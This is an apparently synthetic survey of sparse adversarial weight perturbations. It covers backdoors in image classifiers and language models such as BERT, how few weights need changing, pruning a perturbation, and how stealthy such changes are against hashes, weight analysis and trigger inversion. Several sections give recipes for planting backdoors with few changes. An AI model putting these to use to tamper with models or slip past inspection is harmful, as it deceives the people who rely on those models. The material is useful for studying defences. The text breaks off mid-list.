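# Sparse adversarial changes to neural network weights and how well they stay hidden

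## What it means to change a few weights without being noticed

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a long chain of multiplications and additions. Its weights are the numbers it multiplies by and adds. A modest image classifier has about ten million of them, and a large language model has billions. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that is high when the network does badly on a set of examples and low when it does well. The gradient gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight alone increased slightly. A training algorithm nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss, recomputes the gradient and repeats this many thousands of times.

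A finished network is stored as a file of numbers, and anyone who can write to that file can change what the network does. Let θ be the original weights and θ + δ the altered ones. The weight perturbation δ has one entry per weight, which is zero if that weight is unchanged. *Dormant Neural Trojans* (2022) calls δ an adversarial weight perturbation if the network with weights θ + δ has a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour set off by an input pattern called the trigger. Attackers may also want δ to do other things.

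### The size of a change

Three measures of δ are in common use, and they can rank the same changes differently. The L0 count, or sparsity, is the number of non-zero entries, which is the number of weights changed. A lower count means a sparser change. The changed weights form the support of δ. The L2 size is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The L∞ size is the largest absolute value of any entry. A toy network with five weights shows how the rankings can differ.

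| Perturbation δ | L0 count | L2 size | L∞ size |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.30, −0.20, 0.02, −0.01, 0.01) | 5 | 0.361 | 0.30 |
| (0.30, −0.20, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 0.361 | 0.30 |
| (0.1616, 0.1616, 0.1616, 0.1616, 0.1616) | 5 | 0.361 | 0.162 |

Setting the three smallest entries of the first perturbation to zero reduces the number of changed weights from five to two. The sum of squares falls only from 0.1306 to 0.1300, so the length is still 0.361 to three decimals. Spreading the same length evenly over all five weights roughly halves the largest entry.

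This arithmetic doesn't show whether the perturbation still works without its small entries, which has to be tested by experiment. To a first approximation, δ changes the loss by the sum of each entry times the gradient at that weight. An entry of 0.01 on a weight with a gradient of 100 therefore changes the loss more than an entry of 0.30 on a weight with a gradient of 1.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Neural Networks*, combined two of these limits: a perturbation may touch at most n weights, and its size must equal a small number ε. They worked with ResNet-34, a standard image classifier, which scored 72.5% on the ImageNet photo collection, and used the gradient to choose the most harmful changes. With every weight open to change, a largest entry of 0.01 pushed accuracy down to 0.1%. With only 100 weights open, the same collapse took a largest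 entry of 1, and at 0.1 the network still scored 67.5%. Sparsity had a price here, since each of the few changed weights had to move much further. (The tested sizes rose tenfold at a time, so the factor of 100 is rough.)

### What an attacker might want, and who could do it

The collapse on ImageNet is an example of general damage, the crudest of four aims. Even general damage requires choosing the weights carefully. When Sun and colleagues changed 100 randomly chosen weights by the same amount, accuracy stayed within a tenth of a point of the original. The damage also depends on the network. Under the same limits, a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, was unharmed even when the gradient guided the choice.

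A narrower aim is to make the network mislabel one or a few chosen inputs, such as particular photographs, while the rest keep their correct labels. In *Adversarial Parameter Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, Yu, Wang and Gao (2022) trace this work from "fault injection", which forced an error on one given input, to "fault sneaking", which forced errors on several inputs and preserved the correct labels of others.

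A backdoor also works on inputs that the attacker has never seen. Garg, Kumar, Goel and Liang (2020) describe two aims for the attack in *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?*. The altered classifier M′ should match the original classifier M on an ordinary input x, so that M′(x) = M(x), and it should output the attacker's chosen label y_T when the trigger T is added, so that M′(x + T) = y_T. The trigger was a small blacked-out square in the lower right corner in their image experiments, and the word "trigger" at the start of a sentence in their text experiments.

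Yu and colleagues added loss of robustness to the list. A robust network gives the same answer when someone alters the input very slightly. Their attack barely changes accuracy on unaltered inputs but removes this protection, so small alterations to nearly any input can cause an error. They score the result as γ₁(1 − γ₂), where γ₁ is the fraction of the original accuracy that survives and γ₂ the fraction of the original robustness, each capped at 1. An attack that kept 98% of the accuracy and 10% of the robustness would score 0.98 × 0.90, or about 0.88.

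Government bodies use a coarser scheme. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines model poisoning as an attempt to modify a trained model directly to inject malicious functionality. It distinguishes availability, targeted and backdoor attacks, which correspond to general damage, chosen inputs and backdoors. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) uses the same three categories in guidance that agencies from seven other countries endorsed. Neither lists loss of robustness separately, although a buyer who tests only accuracy would miss that too.

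The most obvious attacker is a supplier. Many organisations download trained models instead of building their own, and Garg and colleagues describe an attacker who alters a public model, then posts it on a look-alike site or breaks into the original host. A supplier rewrites the whole file, so changing ten million weights takes no more effort than changing ten. But an attacker who corrupts a model already in storage or in use must change the stored values one by one. Each extra weight adds work, and the attack may be feasible only if few weights need to change. A supplier's reasons for wanting sparsity are less direct. Fewer changes might disturb the model's ordinary behaviour less, or leave less for an inspector to find.

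### Measuring success and side effects

The attack success rate is the share of targeted inputs on which the altered model does what the attacker wants. For a backdoor, that usually means the share of triggered test inputs that receive the attacker's label. This rate needs to be compared with a baseline, because on a two-class task with balanced classes, an unaltered classifier already gives the attacker's label about half the time. When Garg and colleagues applied their tightest L∞ limit to the weight changes in one text classifier, they measured a success rate of 52% on triggered movie reviews, about the rate expected with no backdoor.

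Side effects are harder to pin down. The usual measure is clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on ordinary inputs that the attacker does not target. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Surgery*, argued that this is too coarse, because two models can have equal accuracy and make different mistakes. They proposed a measure of consistency, the agreement between the original and altered models input by input. If sᵢ is the original model's score on input i, s′ᵢ the altered model's score, and s̄ and s̄′ the two averages, consistency is the Pearson correlation

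C = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(s′ᵢ − s̄′) / √[Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² · Σ(s′ᵢ − s̄′)²],

which equals 1 when the scores rise and fall in perfect step and can go as low as −1.

One of their results shows that a model's individual answers can change while its accuracy stays almost the same. They used ordinary training, with all 110 million weights free to change, to put a backdoor into BERT, a language model that they were using to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The backdoor worked on 100% of triggered reviews. Clean accuracy fell from 93.59% to 93.26%, which was not a statistically significant change, but consistency was only 0.697. If each score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, these figures imply that the original and altered models disagreed on about 37 reviews in every thousand. The altered model got roughly 20 wrong that the original had got right, and 17 right that the original had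 got wrong, so accuracy fell only slightly.

One attack can be more consistent than another by one measure and less consistent by a different one, so a comparison means little unless it names the measure. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *How to Inject Backdoors with Better Consistency*, reported five measures, including the Pearson correlation and the average squared distance between the original and backdoored models' raw class scores. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, they compared plain backdoor training with a variant that penalises changes to weights important for the original task. The variant improved the correlation from 0.697 to 0.739 but slightly worsened the distance, from 1.387 to 1.420.

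### Two kinds of stealth, and what the checker holds

A change to a model's weights has behavioural stealth to the extent that the model's outputs on ordinary inputs don't reveal it, and stealth in the weights to the extent that inspecting the weights doesn't reveal it. A change can have one without the other. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Koffas and two co-authors, 2025) tested 12 backdoor attacks against 17 defences. Attacks that hid the trigger from human eyes, or made triggered inputs look normal inside the network, were still vulnerable to defences that examine the weights.

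Both kinds of stealth depend on what the checker has, as well as on δ. A checker who has only test data can measure clean accuracy. The Australian guidance recommends doing this at the start and periodically, and warns that a tampered test set would make the comparison invalid. Such a test would reveal general damage at once, but it would normally miss a backdoor, because ordinary test inputs do not contain the trigger. It would also miss small side effects. On a thousand test inputs at 93% accuracy, sampling error has a standard deviation of about 0.8 percentage points, more than twice the drop in the BERT experiment.

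A checker who also has the original model can detect changes much more easily. Running both models on the same inputs measures their consistency and reveals the 37 disagreements per thousand, even without correct labels. Subtracting one set of weights from the other gives δ, and sparsity doesn't protect against this test because a single non-zero entry proves a change. The main complication is rounding. Garg and colleagues point out that moving a model to hardware or software with lower numerical precision also changes weights, and that a small perturbation could hide among these errors. A small L∞ size helps it hide, so a sparse perturbation with a few large entries might stand out more than a faint one spread over every weight.

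A user can check a file without a copy of the original by comparing the file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its exact contents, with a published value. In practice any edit changes the hash, even an edit to a single weight, so *Neural Network Surgery* recommends checking SHA-2 hashes, a standard family of such fingerprints. As the Australian guidance notes, this verifies the file's integrity against the source but does not cover modifications made before publication. A dishonest supplier could publish the hash of the altered file, and the check would pass.

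The remaining case, in which the checker has only the delivered weights, is the hardest and probably the most common. TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that began in 2020, concentrated on models after training because many organisations acquire them knowing little or nothing about how they were trained. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) presents the programme's results. One approach, weight analysis, looks for statistical anomalies in the weights without running the model. It is fast, and it worked best on smaller models for which the checker had a reference set of other models. On large, complex models, the traces became statistically insignificant. The other approach, trigger inversion, searches for an input pattern that sets off the suspected backdoor. It needs far more computation and was arguably more successful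 in the programme's competitions. Trigger inversion doesn't fit neatly under either kind of stealth, because it examines the model's behaviour, but on inputs constructed for the purpose.

More recent work gives mixed evidence on whether changes can be detected from the weights alone. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports a statistic that identifies part of a language model's trigger phrase without running the model. It also reports low-effort attacks that broke three successive rules for deciding which weights to read. In theory, a hidden change can escape inspection entirely.

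### Pruning a perturbation and pruning a model

The word "pruning" has two meanings here. Pruning the perturbation sets small entries of δ to zero, which restores those weights to their original values. Pruning the model removes weights or whole neurons (the network's small computing units). If an attack moved a weight from 0.70 to 0.72, pruning the perturbation would return it to 0.70, whereas pruning the model would set it to 0.

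Attackers usually prune δ, the change to the weights, to keep its effect while altering fewer of them, and they need the original weights to do so. Defenders usually prune the model itself to remove a backdoor, often without access to the original. *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (2021), for example, perturbs neurons to find which ones most readily cause errors. In a backdoored network, these neurons tend to be tied to the backdoor, so they are the candidates for removal. A defender who had the original weights would not need to prune, because restoring all of them undoes the attack.

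A perturbation δ can be redundant in two senses. Most of its entries may be unnecessary, so that an attacker can prune them and keep the effect. Alternatively, many different perturbations may have the same effect, perhaps without changing any of the same weights. Evidence for the first kind of redundancy does not establish the second, because an attacker might prune δ from millions of entries to a hundred and those hundred might still be the only set that works.

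Changing three weights has been enough to put a backdoor in an image classifier, so an attack can succeed with a small L0 count (the number of weights changed). It is still unclear how attack success changes as an attacker restores more weights to their original values, and whether the attack becomes easier or harder to detect in the model's behaviour and in its weights. One kind of stealth can improve without the other. Changing fewer weights may preserve more of the model's ordinary behaviour, but each remaining change may have to be larger, and a checker with the original file will notice even one.

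## What the mathematics says about changing few weights instead of all

An attacker who may change only n of a network's weights has to decide which ones to change, in which direction and by how much. For small changes, Sun and colleagues derived an exact answer that depends only on the gradient. Write g for the gradient and k for the number of weights. The first-order approximation to the change in loss is then

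ΔL ≈ g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_kδ_k.

The neglected terms multiply two or more entries of δ together, so they shrink faster than these as δ gets smaller.

### Choosing the best n weights

Under an L∞ limit of ε, the term gᵢδᵢ is at most ε|gᵢ|, reached when weight i moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. No term affects any other, so an attacker who changes n weights raises the loss most by picking those with the largest |gᵢ|. The loss then rises by ε times the sum of their |gᵢ| values.

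An L2 limit caps the length of δ, so a larger change to one weight leaves less room to change the others. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the best δ on a given support is proportional to the gradient there, and the first-order rise in loss is ε times the length of that part of the gradient. This rise is again greatest when the support consists of the n largest gradient entries. Sun and colleagues prove that, for any L_p limit with p ≥ 1, the greatest first-order rise is ε‖h‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1 and h is the gradient with all but its n largest entries set to zero.

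Take a network with six weights and the gradient g = (6, 3, 2, 1, 1, 1).

| | L∞ limit | L2 limit |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in loss, all six weights | 14ε | √52 ε ≈ 7.21ε |
| Rise in loss, best two weights | 9ε | √45 ε ≈ 6.71ε |
| Share of the effect kept | 64% | 93% |
| Size needed to match all six | 1.56ε | 1.07ε |

Dropping four of the six weights reduces the effect by a third under the L∞ limit and by 7% under the L2 limit. The L2 loss is smaller because the best spread-out perturbation already puts most of its length on the two steep weights. To match the full effect, the sparse perturbation must be larger. Under the L∞ limit, each remaining entry grows by a factor of 1.56. Under the L2 limit, the total length grows by a factor of 1.07, and the two remaining entries grow by a factor of about 1.16 because they also take on the length that the other four had.

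How much larger the change must be depends on how unevenly the gradient is spread across the weights. If only one weight had a nonzero gradient, changing it alone would be as effective as changing all of them. If all ten million weights of a classifier had equal gradients, an attacker limited to 100 of them would have to change each one 100,000 times as much to match the effect of changing them all under an L∞ limit. Under an L2 limit, the perturbation would need a norm about 316 times as large.

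The same derivation covers an attacker who wants to insert a backdoor. The attacker uses a loss that is high when triggered inputs fail to get the chosen label, and the signs flip because the attacker wants to lower this loss. But the gradient reliably predicts the loss only for small changes to the original weights. Inserting a backdoor usually takes many training steps, so the weights with the steepest gradients at the start may not be the most useful ones at the end.

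### Why random changes do little

Few weight changes of a given size align closely with the gradient. Let δ be a change to k weights with length ε and a random direction, and let G be the length of the gradient g for those weights. To first order, the loss changes by εG times the cosine of the angle between δ and g. That cosine averages zero, and its typical size is about 1/√k. With six weights this is 0.41, so to first order a random change typically moves the loss about 41% as much as a change of the same length along the gradient. With ten million weights it is about 0.0003, because in that many dimensions nearly all directions are almost perpendicular to any given one.

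The average effect of a random change therefore comes from the second-order term, which involves the Hessian H, the table of second derivatives. Its entry Hᵢⱼ is the rate at which the gradient at weight i changes as weight j changes. Sun and colleagues show that the average rise is of order ε² times the average of the diagonal entries Hᵢᵢ. As ε shrinks, this becomes negligible compared with the worst-case rise, εG.

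They checked this on a language model with 10,000 random perturbations of length 0.0005. In 99.5% of the trials, the loss moved by less than 0.00007. The first-order estimate for a perturbation of the same length along the gradient was 0.044, more than 600 times as much. (The random effects were nearly three times what the first-order formula predicted, though still tiny.)

A network that tolerates random noise in its weights may still be fragile to changes chosen using the gradient. Sun and colleagues moved every weight of their ImageNet classifier by 0.001. Accuracy stayed at 72.5% when the directions were random, but fell to 22.2% when they came from the gradient.

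### How real networks responded

Sun and colleagues tested several networks under an L∞ limit, including the ImageNet classifier. For each network, they computed the gradient once and moved the n weights with the steepest gradients by ε. The table gives each network's score after the change. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one, and the parser's score is the percentage of words it links to the correct word in the sentence.

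| Network and task | Unaltered | All weights, ε = 0.001 | All weights, ε = 0.01 | 100 weights, ε = 0.1 | 100 weights, ε = 1 | 100 weights, ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, ImageNet (accuracy, %) | 72.5 | 22.2 | 0.1 | 67.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 (accuracy, %) | 94.3 | 36.1 | 10.0 | no change | no change | 44.8 |
| Transformer, German to English (BLEU) | 35.33 | 33.62 | 0.17 | 31.68 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
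| Small parser, English (%) | 87.3 | 80.6 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

How much larger the changes must be when fewer weights are changed varies enormously. On ImageNet, changing every weight by just 0.0001 lowered accuracy to 62.2%. Changing only the best 100 weights did less damage than this when each moved by 0.1 and far more when each moved by 1, so equal damage required changes between 1,000 and 10,000 times as large. ResNet-34 has about 22 million weights, and if the gradient were equally large for all of them, the factor would be about 220,000. The smaller measured factor suggests that the gradient is concentrated on relatively few weights, although changes of 0.1 or more are probably too large for the first-order formula to be reliable.

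The CIFAR-10 network is an exception. It was about as fragile as its ImageNet counterpart when every weight could move, but 100 weights had to move by 10 before accuracy dropped noticeably, and by 100 before it fell to the 10% expected from guessing. This may be because its gradient is spread more evenly, or because the gradients came from different data. Sun and colleagues computed the ImageNet gradient on the validation images they then used to measure accuracy, but computed the CIFAR-10 gradient on the training images. A network that already fits its training images almost perfectly has little loss left on them, so that gradient may be a poor guide to what would cause errors on new images. The experiments don't separate these explanations.

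Some parts of a network are also more sensitive than others. When changes were limited to ten weights in one type of component, the normalisation layers were the most fragile in both ResNet-34 and the Transformer. These layers rescale the signals passing through the network, and Sun and colleagues suggest that a slight error in the scale could disrupt everything downstream.

### Taking several steps instead of one

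Sun and colleagues prove that if the loss is smooth and convex (bowl-shaped) near the original weights, their one-step perturbation approaches the worst case as ε goes to zero. The possible error grows with ε and with the square root of the number of weights, so in a large network the guarantee covers only very small changes. For larger changes, an attacker can do better by taking smaller steps and recomputing the gradient between them.

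Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Parameter Defense by Multi-Step Risk Minimization*, developed such a method. Starting from δ = 0, it repeats these steps:

1. Compute the gradient at the current, already altered weights on a batch of examples.
2. Add a small step to δ in the direction that raises the loss fastest.
3. Keep the n largest entries of δ, set the rest to zero, and shrink what remains if it exceeds the size limit.

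The third step, perturbation pruning, is applied after every update. A weight dropped from the set of changed weights can return later if its gradient becomes large enough.

In a ResNet-101, a deeper relative of ResNet-34, changing 100 weights by at most 0.0005 each reportedly cut CIFAR-10 accuracy from 94.5% to 12.8%. The one-step method needed changes thousands of times larger on its own CIFAR-10 network. Part of the difference may come from the network, but the result is also hard to reconcile with another in the same paper. A hundred changes of at most 0.0005 have a combined Euclidean length of at most 0.005. When the multi-step method could change every weight, with a total length of up to 0.02, accuracy fell only to 94.0%. The larger limit allows every change that the smaller one does, so a good search should have found something at least as damaging. Either the search over all weights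 fell far short of the worst case, or the experiment enforced the 100-weight limit more loosely than its definition implies. The figure of 0.0005 is therefore weak evidence about how small a damaging sparse change can be.

### Training a network to resist

The first-order result also suggests a defence. The worst possible rise in loss is ε‖g‖₁ under an L∞ limit on all weights and ε‖g‖₂ under an L2 limit, so a network trained to have a small gradient as well as a low loss should be harder to damage. Sun and colleagues minimise

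L(w) + λ‖g‖_q,

where w stands for the weights and λ sets the importance of the penalty. In some experiments they instead corrupted the weights temporarily during training and minimised a weighted average of the ordinary and corrupted losses, which has nearly the same effect when the corruption is small.

On CIFAR-10, this defense raised the accuracy of the unaltered network from 94.26% to 96.12%. Under a gradient-guided perturbation of length 0.2, the defended network kept 87.92% accuracy and the ordinary one 71.44%. At length 0.5, they fell to 21.42% and 13.77%, so the defense gave little protection against the larger perturbation.

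The later version by Zhang and colleagues takes several corruption steps and minimises the average loss over all of them, including the uncorrupted start. It is closely related to sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that minimises only the loss after a single worst-case step. When 100 weights could change by up to 0.005, an ordinary German-to-English translator fell from 35.32 to 18.30 BLEU, while a defended one stayed at 35.72. The defence helped the image classifier less. With changes limited to 0.0005, the ordinary ResNet-101 scored 12.8% and the defended one scored 21.7%. At a limit of 0.001, both were at chance.

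Protection also depended on which layers had been defended during training. Under an attack confined to the last layer, an English-to-Vietnamese translator scored 0.98 BLEU with no defence, 17.36 with all layers defended, and 30.01 with only the last layer defended. But under an attack on the whole model, the translator with only the last layer defended scored 12.34, lower than the undefended one at 16.54.

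These tests all measure general damage. Training for a flatter loss on ordinary data makes it harder to wreck the network with small weight changes, but it wouldn't necessarily keep out a backdoor, because a backdoor attacker uses a different loss and doesn't want to raise the ordinary one.

### When small entries can go back

An attacker can build a sparse perturbation from nothing by using the gradient to pick weights. Perturbation pruning instead starts with a trained perturbation that may change every weight, then restores some weights to their original values. The gradient is little help in choosing which ones to restore. If the attacker's training has converged, the attacker's loss is at a minimum and its gradient is zero, so the increase in loss from a small adjustment comes from the second-order term.

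Let δ now be the trained perturbation, H the Hessian of the attacker's loss at that point, and u the adjustment made by pruning. If the loss is exactly quadratic, it rises by ½uᵀHu, which is half the sum of Hᵢⱼuᵢuⱼ over all pairs of weights. Restoring weight i and leaving the rest alone means uᵢ = −δᵢ with every other entry zero, so

cost with the rest fixed = ½Hᵢᵢδᵢ².

By this formula, removing the smallest entries raises the loss least when the curvatures Hᵢᵢ are about equal. If the curvatures differ, ranking entries by size can be wrong. Removing an entry of 0.02 on a weight with curvature 100 raises the loss by 0.020, while removing an entry of 0.10 on a weight with curvature 1 raises it by only 0.005. Pruning by size would remove the 0.02 entry first, even though that raises the loss four times as much.

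The attacker can also retrain the remaining entries after restoring weight i. The best adjustment minimises ½uᵀHu subject to uᵢ = −δᵢ. A Lagrange multiplier μ turns this into Hu = μeᵢ, where eᵢ has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. Hence u = μH⁻¹eᵢ, and the constraint gives μ = −δᵢ/[H⁻¹]ᵢᵢ. Substituting back,

cost with the rest re-optimised = δᵢ² / (2[H⁻¹]ᵢᵢ).

This is never more than the cost with the rest fixed, since the attacker could always choose to leave the other entries alone. It can be much less. Suppose two weights have the Hessian

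H = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]],

so that they do nearly the same job, and the trained perturbation is (0.20, 0.50). Restoring the first weight costs ½ × 0.20² = 0.0200 if the second stays put. The diagonal entries of H⁻¹ are 1/0.19, or about 5.26, so retuning brings the cost down to 0.0038, about a fifth as much. The second entry moves from 0.50 to 0.68 to take over the work of the first.

The remaining change has grown here too, but this doesn't always happen. If the second entry had been −0.50, the two changes would have had opposing effects, and retuning would have shrunk the remaining change to −0.32.

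The reduction grows steeply with the overlap between the weights, and is about fiftyfold when the overlap is 0.99 instead of 0.9. When the overlap is exactly 1, H has no inverse, and only the sum of the perturbation's two entries affects the loss. The attacker can then restore either weight without changing the loss by adding its entry to the other. In this small example the two kinds of redundancy coincide, since one entry is unnecessary and many perturbations work equally well.

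Overlap has the opposite effect when an attacker restores many weights at once without retuning. Suppose a thousand small entries, equal in size and sign, are on weights that each have curvature 1 and overlap with one another at 0.9. Restoring them together raises the loss by about 900 times the sum of the increases from restoring each one alone. Entries that look negligible individually can matter a great deal together, so an attacker who wants to prune nearly all of δ has reason to prune gradually and retrain between steps.

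### The origin of these formulas

The two formulas come from research on making networks smaller, where the same algebra is applied to a weight wᵢ going to zero instead of an entry of δ. *Methods for Pruning Deep Neural Networks* (2020) traces the fixed-rest formula to Optimal Brain Damage, by LeCun and colleagues in 1990, and the re-optimised one to Optimal Brain Surgeon, by Hassibi and colleagues in 1993. Hassibi's group objected that ignoring the off-diagonal entries of H was a strong assumption. On a very small network trained to compute XOR (true when exactly one of two inputs is true), their method was better at finding the right weights to delete than Optimal Brain Damage or deleting the smallest weights.

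Optimal Brain Damage needed three approximations. It dropped all terms beyond the second order and assumed that training had reached a minimum. It also treated the weights as uncorrelated because, as *Masking Adversarial Damage* (2022) explains, the full Hessian was intractable. For ten million weights, the Hessian would have a hundred trillion entries.

An attacker who prunes δ faces the same problems. The assumption that training has reached a minimum can easily fail, because an attacker may stop training as soon as the backdoor works. *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning* (2020) keeps the gradient term in the model. For a single restored weight, that term adds −gᵢδᵢ to the estimated change in loss, which can outweigh the curvature term if δᵢ is small enough. The quadratic approximation is also least reliable when the attacker restores almost every weight, because the adjustment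 u is then nearly as large as δ.

Researchers still use both formulas. *S³* (2026) extends them to groups of weights removed together, accounting for the overlaps within each group. *Thanos* (2025) applies the Optimal Brain Surgeon analysis to large language models, though it swaps the attributions of the two early papers. *Effective pruning of task-trained recurrent neural networks using noisy fluctuations* (2026) includes a version that keeps H manageable by computing it from the inputs to the layer being pruned. This version ranks connections by squared weight divided by the matching diagonal entry of the inverse of H, removes the lowest-ranked in one pass, and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate.

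Plain retraining is a cruder substitute for that adjustment, but it needs no Hessian. The survey *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021) reports that many studies found retraining crucial, both after each pruning step and at the end. It credits the reasoning to Janowsky, who pointed out in 1989 that there is no reason to expect the remaining weights to stay optimal once others are removed. The same reasoning applies to pruning a perturbation. If an attack fails after a single round of pruning by size, the attacker may have removed the wrong entries, or may have kept the right ones without retuning them.

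### Fewer changes and fewer side effects

*Neural Network Surgery*, by Zhang and colleagues, gives a theoretical argument that a sparse change disturbs behavior on ordinary inputs less, which none of the above shows. The argument uses a perceptron, a simple classifier that multiplies each of its d inputs by a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total is positive and 0 otherwise.

The argument concerns the VC dimension of a family of classifiers, a standard measure of its capacity. This is the largest number N for which some set of N inputs exists that the family can label in all 2ᴺ possible ways. A perceptron whose d weights are all free has VC dimension d. Zhang and colleagues considered the family of perceptrons that an attacker can reach from a given one by changing at most m weights, and proved that

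m ≤ VC ≤ 2(m + 1) log₂(ed/(m + 1)),

where e ≈ 2.718, provided that m is positive and less than d/e − 1.

The lower bound follows from inputs that are zero except in m chosen positions. Only the m weights at those positions affect the output, and the attacker controls all of them, so the family contains a perceptron with m free weights.

For the upper bound, fix the support first. The altered total is the original total plus a contribution from the m changed weights, so the classifier behaves like a perceptron with m + 1 inputs. The Sauer–Shelah lemma then limits the number of ways it can label N inputs to (eN/(m + 1))^(m+1). The attacker also chooses the support, and the number of possible supports multiplies this count. If the family can produce all 2ᴺ labellings, then 2ᴺ can't exceed the product, and solving for N gives the bound. (The published proof counts at most (d/m)^m supports, which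 is too few. The correct limit is (ed/m)^m. The bound survives the correction, with help from the fact that the VC dimension can't exceed d.)

For a perceptron with ten million weights and 100 changes, the VC dimension is between 100 and about 3,640. If every weight could change, it would be ten million. If which 100 weights could change were fixed in advance, it would be at most 101, so most of the upper bound comes from the attacker's freedom to choose which weights to change.

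A family of models with low capacity can't vary its answers arbitrarily on a large set of inputs. So if an attacker finds a sparse change that leaves the model's answers the same on a sample much larger than the family's VC dimension, standard learning theory implies that the changed model will probably agree with the original on most new inputs of the same kind. If all the weights could change, the attacker would need a far larger sample for the same assurance.

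The bound describes everything the attacker could reach, not the particular change the attacker makes. Many perceptrons have a bias, a weight whose input is always 1. Adding a large enough number to the bias makes the classifier output 1 on every ordinary input. This changes only one weight, the lowest capacity the theorem covers, yet it changes the output for every ordinary input that used to get 0. Conversely, changing all ten million weights by a billionth each would alter almost no outputs. Capacity depends only on how many weights the attacker can change, whereas side effects also depend on the size of the changes, which weights are changed and whether the attacker tried to preserve the original behaviour.

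The theorem also does not cover deep networks, in which a change to an early layer passes through all the later ones. The upper bound falls steadily as m falls. In the surgery experiments of Zhang and colleagues, however, consistency improved as they changed fewer weights, then collapsed when they changed too few.

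## Experiments that prune a full perturbation down to a few weights

The algebra gives an attacker a reason to train a perturbation on many weights and then restore most of them. *Fault injection attack on deep neural network* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2017) describes an early version of this idea. It proposes two attacks meant to make a trained classifier mislabel one chosen image. The single bias attack changes one number, and the gradient descent attack changes many weights and then restores most of them.

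### One number, or many weights cut back

In a classifier's last layer, each class has its own score and bias (a constant added to that score), so adding 5.1 to the "ship" bias raises the ship score by 5.1 on every image. The classifier then labels as a ship any image on which the ship score trailed the leading score by less than 5.1, such as a cat photograph that scored 9 for cat and 4 for ship. *Attacking Deep Learning AI Hardware with Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (2021) attributes the attack to the fact that some of a network's parameters control its outputs linearly.

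Changing a bias in an earlier layer can also work. According to Dumont, Moëllic and colleagues (2021), in *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models*, the change must be severe and the network's neurons must use ReLU, a function that leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. ReLU is presumably needed because it has no upper limit, whereas a function that levels off would cap the effect of a single bias.

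*Fault Sneaking Attack* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tested a version of its attack that changed only the last-layer biases of a network that reads handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. This version could redirect one or two chosen images but failed completely with four. Changing that layer's weights instead redirected eight images, though redirecting even one took 236 changes.

In the gradient descent attack, the attacker picks an image and a wrong label, computes how the probability of that label responds to each weight, and adjusts the weights to raise it. By the time the model's label for the image changes, many weights have changed. Liu and colleagues therefore added a step called modification compression. As Zhao and colleagues describe it, the step sets the smallest entry of δ, the vector of weight changes, to zero, checks that the attack still works, and repeats. *Defensive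 Dropout for Hardening Deep Neural Networks under Adversarial Attacks* (2018) also mentions a layer-by-layer search.

Removing the smallest entries makes sense if δ is a single step along the gradient, because those entries belong to the weights that contribute least. If that step pushed the image a little further than necessary, the attacker can restore some of these weights to their original values without retuning. The argument weakens as the attack takes more steps, because δ no longer follows a single gradient.

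Even after compression, the changes were not very sparse. Dumont and colleagues report around 1,000 altered weights, depending strongly on the layer, and say that a typical ResNet on CIFAR-10 still needed hundreds. All the tests were simulations.

The side effects were large for an attack on a single image. Zhao and colleagues report that, in the best case, it reduced clean accuracy by 3.86 percentage points on MNIST and 2.35 on CIFAR-10. Their own attack reduced it by 0.8 and 1.0 points when they also required the network's predictions on nearly a thousand other images to stay the same. Compression as they describe it has no such requirement, so it can keep a weight change that helps with the chosen image even if that change harms accuracy on many others.

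*Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits* (2021) also attributes the gradient descent attack's relatively poor clean accuracy to its use of only the target image. In one CIFAR-10 comparison, on networks with weights stored at low precision, the attack succeeded 99.8% of the time and flipped about 27 stored bits on average, while ordinary retraining with no limit on flips changed about 392.

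### Three ways to keep a backdoor sparse

In *Neural Network Surgery*, Zhang and colleagues attempted the harder task of creating a backdoor that works on unseen inputs without changing the model's other answers. Their baseline was ordinary training on poisoned data, with every weight free to change. They poisoned each training example with 50% probability by adding the trigger and, where necessary, changing the label to the attacker's choice. They compared this baseline with three families of methods that limit the number of changed weights (the L0 count).

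The first family adds a penalty to the attacker's loss L. Penalising the number of changed weights directly would give training no usable gradient, so Zhang and colleagues penalised the sum of the absolute changes, known as the L1 norm, and minimised

L(θ + δ) + λ‖δ‖₁,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. After each training step they applied soft thresholding, which moves every entry of δ towards zero by a fixed amount γ and stops at zero:

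δᵢ → sign(δᵢ) · max(|δᵢ| − γ, 0), with γ = learning rate × λ.

The learning rate scales the size of each training step. If the learning rate is 0.01 and λ is 0.1, then γ is 0.001. An entry of 0.0004 becomes exactly zero, and an entry of 0.03 becomes 0.029.

The second family fixes the support beforehand, then trains only those n weights, starting from their original values. Zhang and colleagues tried four ways of choosing them:

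- **At random.**
- **By gradient.** Take the n weights with the steepest gradients in the original model, as in the first-order rule of Sun and colleagues.
- **By change.** Train a complete backdoored model as a reference, then take the n weights that moved furthest.
- **By share of loss reduction.** Train the same reference model, then estimate how much each weight's movement contributed to lowering the loss.

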